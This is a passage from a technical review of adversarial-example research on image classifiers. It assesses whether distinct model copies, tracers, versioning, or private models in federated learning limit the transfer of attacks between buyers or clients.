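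All the copies used the same architecture, VGG-19, so varied or hidden designs can't explain these low rates. The choice of attacks probably explains much of them. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that fools the attacker's own copy, so their examples end up very close to that copy's decision boundary. Mahmood and colleagues' stronger attacks transferred between separately trained copies of the same network at least 85% of the time on CIFAR-10. An attacker who expects the victim's copy to differ would push examples further past the boundary, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test this against a single copy.

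The methods that need little computation also depend on preventing buyers from inspecting their copies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues assume that buyers can only submit images and see labels, because the model runs on a remote server or in protected hardware. A buyer who extracted the model could remove R and attack M, which every rewritten copy shares. Retraining M for each buyer would reduce this risk, but would require the computation that rewriting avoids.

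### Buyers who collude

An attacker can buy several copies under different names and look for an image that fools them all. Averaging the copies cancels much of what is specific to each and leaves what they share.

Suppose each copy's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine between two copies' gradients is then 1/10, so an attacker with one copy needs 10 times the smallest possible L2 change to fool another. Averaging the gradients of ten copies reduces the private part to 3/√10, or about 0.95. The cosine between this average and another copy's gradient is about 0.23, so the attacker needs about 4.4 times the smallest change.

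Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested such an attack by running DeepFool on the average output of several copies and keeping only the examples that fooled every copy. They gave the attacker the weights, assuming a determined buyer could recover them. The success rate against a new copy rose with the number of copies used in the attack, whether the copies were made by retraining alone or by retraining combined with QIM, although QIM still helped.

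In a follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that attack success against the original attractors increases linearly and would eventually reach 100%. They also measured how much of the change in the correct class's score came from the attractor. Most of it usually did with one copy, as intended, but the attractor's influence was noticeably weaker with eight.

Their solution is to vary the attractor's weight from image to image, according to the gap between M's two highest probabilities. The weight is high when the gap is very small or very large, and close to zero in between. For a large gap, they set the weight just below the value that would change the answer. If the top two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.02 and the attractor's scores differ by at most 0.5, the weight is just under 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. For a small gap, they choose the largest weight that lowers accuracy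 on such images by no more than 0.5%. The weight changes as the attack alters the image, so the attack's goal keeps shifting and it may cycle without making progress.

Under the same DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 colluding copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang also tried a Boundary Attack that has to keep fooling every colluder's copy. Its success rate rose much more slowly than against fixed attractors. The attack couldn't handle more than ten copies, so they leave open whether the rate would level off.

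Neither attack was fully adaptive. The DeepFool attack dates from the earlier defence, and the modified Boundary Attack doesn't account for the changing weights. Zhang, Fang and Chang argue that an attacker who avoided the attractors would get stuck where the weight is low, but they don't report testing this. A defence that misleads the attacker's search has much in common with obfuscated gradients. An attacker could bypass the attractors by training an ordinary surrogate and making high-confidence adversarial examples on it.

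The new attractors also seemed to protect the attacker's own copy. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump fooled it 44.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% with fixed attractors. Part of this difference may come from the new tests limiting the L2 change to 1.0. The figures for fixed attractors are identical to those in the 2021 paper, which mentions no such limit. Again, every copy was a VGG-19.

### Tracing an attack to its source

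Giving users different copies can also help a seller find out who made an adversarial example. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, pair a shared classifier with a small network, called a tracer, that differs in each copy. They train the tracer to react strongly to tiny changes, so an attack on a copy tends to change the tracer's output more than the classifier's.

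To find the source, the investigator runs the example through every tracer and calculates

tracer's score for the wrong class − tracer's score for the correct class

The copy with the largest difference is the likely source. If three tracers give differences of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.2, the example probably came from the first buyer's copy.

With five copies, this method identified the right copy 70% to 98% of the time, depending on the attack, the network and the tracer's weight in the output. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At the highest weight tested, the rate was always above 90%.

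Tracing matters most when an adversarial example also fools other buyers' copies, because that is when it does harm. In one test, 342 of 1,000 examples transferred to other copies, and Fang and colleagues traced 94% of them. In another test, which used the HopSkipJump attack, only 108 transferred, and they traced 75%.

Collusion also weakens tracing. When an attacker used two copies at once to make adversarial examples, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Accuracy recovered to 97.5% when each copy had a differently trained classifier as well as a different tracer, but this again requires training a classifier for every copy.

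The rule always identifies one of the seller's copies as the source. If the attacker had made the example on an unrelated surrogate, the rule could therefore implicate an innocent buyer. Fang and colleagues tested only examples made on the seller's copies.

*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem. In an earlier workshop version, Cheng and Min (2022) describe giving each copy a random mask as a watermark, with one tracing method for investigators who have the original image and another for those who don't.

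### Replacing a version after a leak

Unlike a seller, who has to supply many copies at once, a company that runs its own service can use one version at a time and replace it if it leaks. This is the case most like changing a cryptographic key, and Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) study it in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. The company has to notice each leak, and each replacement has to withstand a stronger attack than the last, because the attacker keeps every leaked version and can attack them all together.

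Ding and colleagues keep the architecture and the original training data, but for each version they add a different set of artificial images to each class. Each version therefore learns some features that are unrelated to the task and that other versions lack. They choose the images to reduce the transfer of attacks from all earlier versions, and report much better robustness than existing methods on three image tasks. The company doesn't have to decide in advance how many versions it will need, as it would with a set of disjoint models.

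They reject some simpler ways of making a new version, such as retraining on the same data with new starting weights or with the images in a different order, because they expect the resulting models to be similar and share many adversarial examples. That expectation fits Mahmood and colleagues' results better than the low transfer rates for retraining that Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured with weaker attacks. Even with DVERGE, a method designed to make networks diverse, the transfer rate between pairs in a set of five networks was 79%.

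Ding and colleagues also consider giving each version a different architecture. They object that only a few architectures may perform well on a difficult task, and that using a different one does not by itself ensure that attacks transfer less.

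## Federated learning clients with their own models

Unlike customers who each receive a different model from a seller, clients in federated learning do the training themselves, so each could choose its own architecture and keep it private. According to premise 4, one client's model would then reveal nothing useful about another's. But the most common form of federated learning requires every client to use the same architecture, and all clients end up with the same weights.

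### Federated averaging

The usual method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends the current weights to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
3. Each client sends its new weights back, but not its data.
4. The server averages the weights, and clients with more data count for more.

Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, write the last step as

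θ = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · θᵢ

where θᵢ is client i's list of weights, nᵢ is its number of training examples, and n is the total. Suppose three clients have 100, 100 and 200 examples, and after training they have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one of the weights. The new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Averaging the clients' parameters only makes sense if each parameter has the same role in every client's network, so all the clients need the same architecture. Every client also receives the averaged model, so each has white-box access to everyone else's model and doesn't need to rely on adversarial examples transferring from a different one.

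Chang and colleagues point out that averaging weights also lets a single malicious client ruin the shared model by sending bad ones, and that weights leak information about the data used to train them. They let clients keep their models private because of these problems, not because of adversarial examples.

### Sharing predictions instead of weights

Clients can also learn from each other through distillation. *FedAL* (Han, Shi and Huang, 2023) describes a well-known version called FedMD, in which all the clients have the same small set of unlabelled public examples. Each client trains on its private data, runs its model on the public examples and sends the outputs to the server. The server returns the average output for each example, and each client trains its model to match these averages. If three clients give a public image probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for "cat", all three then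 train towards 0.7.

The outputs have the same format whatever network produced them, so each client can use a different architecture without disclosing it. Han and colleagues write that clients may want to hide their architectures to further protect against privacy leaks.

Cronus works in a similar way but replaces the simple average with one that malicious clients can't easily distort. Chang and colleagues found that the strongest attacks by malicious clients lowered its accuracy by only about 2%. They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a client's training data. They report that sharing predictions significantly reduces this risk. When clients also trained their models to resist membership inference, the attacker did little better than guessing.

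None of this shows that private models are safe from adversarial examples. Membership inference works when a model responds differently to its training examples than to other inputs, while an adversarial example requires only that the input be close to a boundary between classes. A network trained entirely on public photographs has no private records to leak, but PGD works as easily against it as against any other undefended network.

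FedAL stands for federated distillation "enabled by adversarial learning". A network on the server, the adversary, is trained to identify which client produced each output, while the clients train to make their outputs indistinguishable. The method aims to improve accuracy when clients have very different data. Despite its name, it doesn't involve adversarial examples.

Sharing predictions could even help an attacker. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a target's predictions normally has to query the target for them. A FedMD client receives the average predictions of all the clients without querying them, and trains its own model to match them in normal training. If the resulting models have similar decision boundaries, that client already has a good surrogate for the others.

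This isn't certain, because models can agree on ordinary images without sharing many adversarial examples, as Abdelnabi and Fritz's adversarially disjoint models do. But those models were specially trained to share few adversarial examples, whereas distillation makes clients' models more alike.

### One client attacking another

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how well clients can attack each other. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and compared federated averaging with two alternatives: training each client alone on its own data, and FedEM, in which the clients trained together but each ended up with a personalised model.

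Every client attacked every other client by running ten steps of untargeted PGD on its own model, with an L2 limit of 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a large change, typically about 21 levels out of 255. The researchers also simulated an outsider who took no part in training and used a separately trained shared model as a surrogate.

The table shows the clients' average accuracy, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training.

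| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked by another client | Attacked by the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Local models | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Personalised models, adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Local models, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |

The 0% accuracy for the shared model is a white-box result, since attacker and victim have the same weights. The outsider, without those weights, still reduced accuracy to 2%, so hiding the weights of an ordinary shared model from outsiders would have given almost no protection in this test.

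Local models lost only 5 percentage points of accuracy when another client attacked them, but they were right only 38% of the time before the attack. A client that trained alone to protect itself would therefore give up 55 points of ordinary accuracy. Some of the apparent robustness may also come from training on few examples, mostly from a few classes. A model trained this way may favour those classes whatever the image shows, and small changes to the image won't affect that preference.

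Personalised models fall in between, with 76% accuracy on unaltered images and 13% under attack. Part of the drop may not be due to the attack, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images using the victim's own data but made the adversarial examples from the attacker's data, which may contain classes that the victim's model handles badly even without an attack.

The results on other data were similar, with one exception. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, another client's attack reduced the shared model's accuracy to 0% and the personalised models' accuracy to 13%. The exception was a dataset of real and fake news articles. Clients that trained alone on it did better than the shared model even without an attack, at 79% compared with 61%, so they would have had no reason to accept the shared model's weakness.

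### What a personalised model still shares

FedEM assumes that each client's data is a mixture of a few underlying kinds, three in these tests. The clients jointly train one component network for each kind, and each client combines the components in its own proportions:

client's model = π₁h₁ + π₂h₂ + π₃h₃

The proportions add up to 1. The server averages each component across the clients and returns it to all of them, so an attacking client has all three of the victim's components. The attacker lacks only the victim's proportions, which makes this a grey-box attack.

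Such an attacker can do better by attacking all the components at once than by attacking only their own mixture. Suppose the three components give an altered image scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 for the correct class, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 for the same wrong class. The wrong class scores higher than the correct one in every component, so it also scores higher in every possible mixture of them. The image can therefore fool every client, even if the attacker doesn't know how any client weights the components. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet in much the same way, by fooling many autoencoders at once.

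Kim and colleagues let up to three clients collude, each with a different kind of data, and averaged the changes that each had computed separately for the same image. This made the attack more successful against FedEM. Searching for a single change that fools all three components would probably work even better, so the 13% figure likely overstates how robust the personalised models are.

### Adding adversarial training

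Adversarial training raised the shared model's accuracy under the outsider's attack from 2% to 77%, but only to 30% when the attacker was another client. Keeping the weights private therefore improved accuracy under attack by up to 47 percentage points once the model was itself somewhat robust. However, the outsider's surrogate seems to have had only ordinary training, and an adversarially trained one might have been more effective.

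Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. Clients replace about half of their training data with adversarial versions, and those with more computing power can do extra work for those with less. This raised accuracy under another client's attack to 48%, compared with 30% for the shared model. But the personalised models were less accurate on unaltered images (66% compared with 80%) and less robust against the outsider (62% compared with 77%).

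The combination seems to work partly by increasing the distance between the clients' decision boundaries. Kim and colleagues measured this distance for pairs of clients, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for separately trained networks. Adversarial training increased the average distance from 4.5 to 32.7 in the directions that attacks use, but only from 6.8 to 8.8 in ordinary directions. The colluding clients also had much less success against pFedDef, though they still averaged their changes instead of attacking all the components together.

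All the image models in this study were MobileNetV2 networks, so the results show the effect of different weights across clients, but not whether different architectures would add to it.

### A bound that depends on the distance between weights

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, tried to explain mathematically when an attack transfers between clients. They studied FedProx, a variant of federated averaging in which each client adds a penalty to its training loss:

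(μ/2) · ‖w − w_shared‖²

The penalty lets a client's weights w adapt to its own data but keeps them close to the shared ones.

Their theorem compares the loss that an adversarial example x′ causes on the attacker's model with the loss it causes on the victim's. If the losses are close, an example that fools the attacker's model should fool the victim's too. The proof begins with

|loss(w_A, x′) − loss(w_V, x′)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

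where w_A and w_V are the two clients' weights and ι is a constant that limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. The rest of the proof limits the distance between the weights, using the difference between the shares of each class in the two clients' data. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer best between clients with similar data.

The theorem as printed has two mistakes. It adds two terms that the proof multiplies. It also adds up the differences in class shares without taking absolute values. If the attacker has 70% cats and 30% dogs and the victim has 20% cats and 80% dogs, the differences are −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 0. The sum is always 0 because each client's shares add up to 1, so the formula would imply that all clients have identical weights. The experiments use absolute differences, which would give 1.0 here, and presumably the theorem should too.

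Even when corrected, the theorem doesn't support premise 4. The distance ‖w_A − w_V‖ is defined only if the two lists of weights have the same length and layout, so it isn't defined between a client with a VGG network and a client with a ResNet. The proof also assumes that both clients began the round with the same shared weights.

The other difficulty is that the theorem gives only an upper bound on the difference between the losses. If the weights are close together, the losses must be close too, so the attack should transfer, but the losses may differ a great deal or not at all when the weights are far apart.

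A large distance between two models' weights doesn't guarantee any protection, because the models may still compute the same function. The small network used earlier to explain backpropagation is an example. Its weights, in order, are 2, −1, −3, 2, 3 and 4. Swapping the two hidden units changes the list to −3, 2, 2, −1, 4 and 3. The distance between the two lists is √70, or about 8.4, which is larger than the length of either list as a vector, about 6.6. But the two networks give the same score for every input, so every adversarial example for one also fools the other.

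Xiong and colleagues tested two architectures in separate experiments. Attacks tended to succeed less often as the distance between weights grew, and the gap between the losses tended to be larger when the clients' data differed more. But the practical effect was small. When attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255, the undefended models' accuracy was below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, even when the clients had uneven data.

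Xiong and colleagues tested a defence that combined adversarial training with a filter on the input, and found lower robustness when data was spread unevenly across clients. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG11 network, accuracy under one of the attacks was 83.3% with evenly spread data and 52.6% with uneven data. Accuracy on unaltered images fell much less, from 92.6% to 83.6%. Differences between clients may therefore hinder the transfer of attacks, but they also make it harder to train a robust model together.

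### Clients who pool their data

Clients don't always have easy access to the shared model. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, where the model sits inside an app that encrypts its communications. The paper assumes attackers can't access the weights, although other researchers have extracted hundreds of models from Android apps. Its attackers behave normally during training, then pool their data to train a surrogate model.

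The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, so each had 500 images. They measured how often an adversarial example that fooled the surrogate also fooled the shared model, counting only images that both had originally classified correctly. The attack was PGD with a limit of 8/255, and the shared model was a ResNet-50.

With data from 20 clients, 90% of the adversarial examples transferred. With data from one client, only about 3% did, but two standard techniques for limited data, randomly altering the training images and using a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, raised this to 36%. The rate was 48% with two clients' data, and over 80% with three clients' data and the stronger AutoAttack.

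A surrogate trained without federated averaging on all 100 clients' data transferred only 71.9% of its examples, fewer than the surrogate trained on a fifth of the data. Li and colleagues suggest that with enough data, the main remaining difference between the surrogate and the target is that only the target was trained by federated averaging. When the attackers divided their data into parts and trained the surrogate by federated averaging, the transfer rate rose to as much as 99%. They didn't need to know how the data was actually divided among the clients.

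The paper also concludes that federated models are more robust to transfer attacks than conventionally trained ones, but this advantage disappears when the attacker imitates the training method. Attacks built on conventional surrogates fooled conventional targets 91.5% of the time and federated targets 71.9% of the time. Attacks built on federated surrogates fooled federated targets 99.8% of the time.

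Surrogates worked less well when they were trained on similar images that the shared model had never seen, and they were ineffective when trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. A client that takes part in the training therefore has an advantage over an outsider, even if it never sees anyone else's weights or architecture. The advantage would probably be smaller if each client trained its own model, because the attackers' data would then affect the victim's model only indirectly, through shared predictions.

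Li and colleagues also used surrogates whose architectures differed from the shared model's. Transfer again decreased as clients' data became less alike and as the server averaged more clients in each round. This suggests that the trends don't depend on matching architectures, but it doesn't measure how much a mismatch weakens the attack.

### Models with different architectures

Kim, Li and Xiong all studied clients that share one architecture, so none of their experiments covers the situation in premise 4, where one client attacks another with a different one. Tests outside federated learning have compared how well attacks transfer between different kinds of network, and some found large differences.

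The closest study is *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, by Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025). They trained groups of three, five or seven models, each on a separate part of CIFAR-10, and averaged the models' predictions. In some groups, each model had a randomly chosen architecture, such as VGG, DenseNet or MobileNet. In others, all the models had the same architecture, but each still had its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay, which control how the weights change during training.

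The attacker used several surrogates at once and limited changes to the input to 8/255. The attack, called Common Weakness, looks for changes that should work on many different models. The table gives the average robust accuracy over this attack and two variants. The standard ensemble is a group of models all trained on the full dataset.

| Models in the group | Standard ensemble | Same architecture, own data and settings | Different architectures, own data and settings |
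|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 60% | 66% |
| 5 | 35% | 70% | 72% |
| 7 | 37% | 74% | 76% |

Using different architectures increased robust accuracy by only 2 to 6 percentage points. In a pooled analysis of all their CIFAR-10 results, Andreina and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Varying the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, made no significant difference either.

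They attribute a gain of 34.5 points to choosing settings separately for each model. But the standard ensembles also had the full dataset, so this figure includes the effect of dividing the data. The gain didn't appear on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, where even the standard ensembles kept about 95% accuracy under attack.

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) also compare the groups' gradients with the surrogates' in an extended version published under the same title. In groups that varied everything, the average cosine similarity was 0.028 with three models and 0.020 with seven. The gradients were almost perpendicular, as Liu and colleagues had found for ImageNet networks, but the attack still fooled the groups on about 27% to 34% of images.

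This study is good evidence against relying on varied architectures, but it doesn't settle premise 4. The target was the combined answer of a group, which is harder to fool than one client's model. The attacker also used several surrogates, as a careful attacker would, and this may have covered many of the differences between architectures. A different architecture might be more of an obstacle to a client that attacks with only its own model.

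### What training settings can do

A later study, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), examined the training settings more closely and helped separate their effect from that of the data. It used groups of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, again with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attacker could transfer examples from ten surrogates of various architectures or run Square Attack with at most 500 queries.

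Dividing the data had a large effect by itself. With the usual learning rate of 0.1, groups of seven models that each trained on all the data had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack. Groups of seven that each trained on a separate part of the data had 63%, but their accuracy on unaltered images was 86%, compared with 96% for the models trained on all the data.

With only three models, dividing the data helped much less, and the learning rate mattered more.

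| Three models with separate data | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92% | 83% |
| Transfer attack | 7% | 66% |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 48% | 32% |

Lowering the learning rate made transfer much harder but made the query attack easier. Zimmer and Karame explain this by how smoothly the loss changes with the input. A low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss changes more abruptly, so its gradient has less in common with the gradients of typical surrogates, which are smoother. But abrupt changes also mean that a smaller alteration to the input may cause a mistake, and an attacker who queries the model directly can find that alteration.

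A client needs settings that resist both transfer attacks and query attacks, unless nobody else can query its model. The 500-query attack reduced accuracy to between 16% and 48% across all the learning rates and group sizes tested with separate data. For groups with evenly divided data, the best compromise found had 87% accuracy on unaltered images, 62% under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack. Adversarial training did better against both attacks, at about 69% and 68%, but took far more computation.

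All ten surrogates in the transfer tests used the default training settings. An attacker who knew or guessed that the victim had used a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way, but the study doesn't test whether this would make the attack effective again. If it did, a client would have more reason to hide its learning rate than its architecture.

### Hiding part of a shared model

Clients could instead keep a common model, with part of it hidden from them. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) proposes a defence called Pelta, which runs the first layers of each client's model in a protected area of the processor that the client can't read. Backpropagation reaches these layers last, so a malicious client can calculate most of the gradient but not the final part that leads to the pixels.

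In the small network from earlier, suppose the layer that computes h₁ and h₂ is inside the protected area. At x = (1, 1), the attacker can still see that the score rises three times as fast as h₁. But without the hidden weights 2 and −1, they can't tell which pixel to brighten and which to darken in order to lower h₁.

The paper reports that Pelta made six white-box attacks less effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks included PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which both need the missing part of the gradient.

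Attackers can get the gradient in other ways. If they can read the values that leave the protected area, they can measure the missing part of the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. They can also train a stand-in for the protected layers, as attackers have done against other defences that block the gradient. Or they can use Square Attack or HopSkipJump, which don't need the gradient.

Query attacks suit a dishonest client particularly well. The limits and checks that a company can put on queries to its own servers don't apply to a copy on the client's device unless the protected hardware enforces them. Because all the clients still have the same model, an image that fools the attacker's copy after 10,000 private attempts will fool every other client's copy on the first try.
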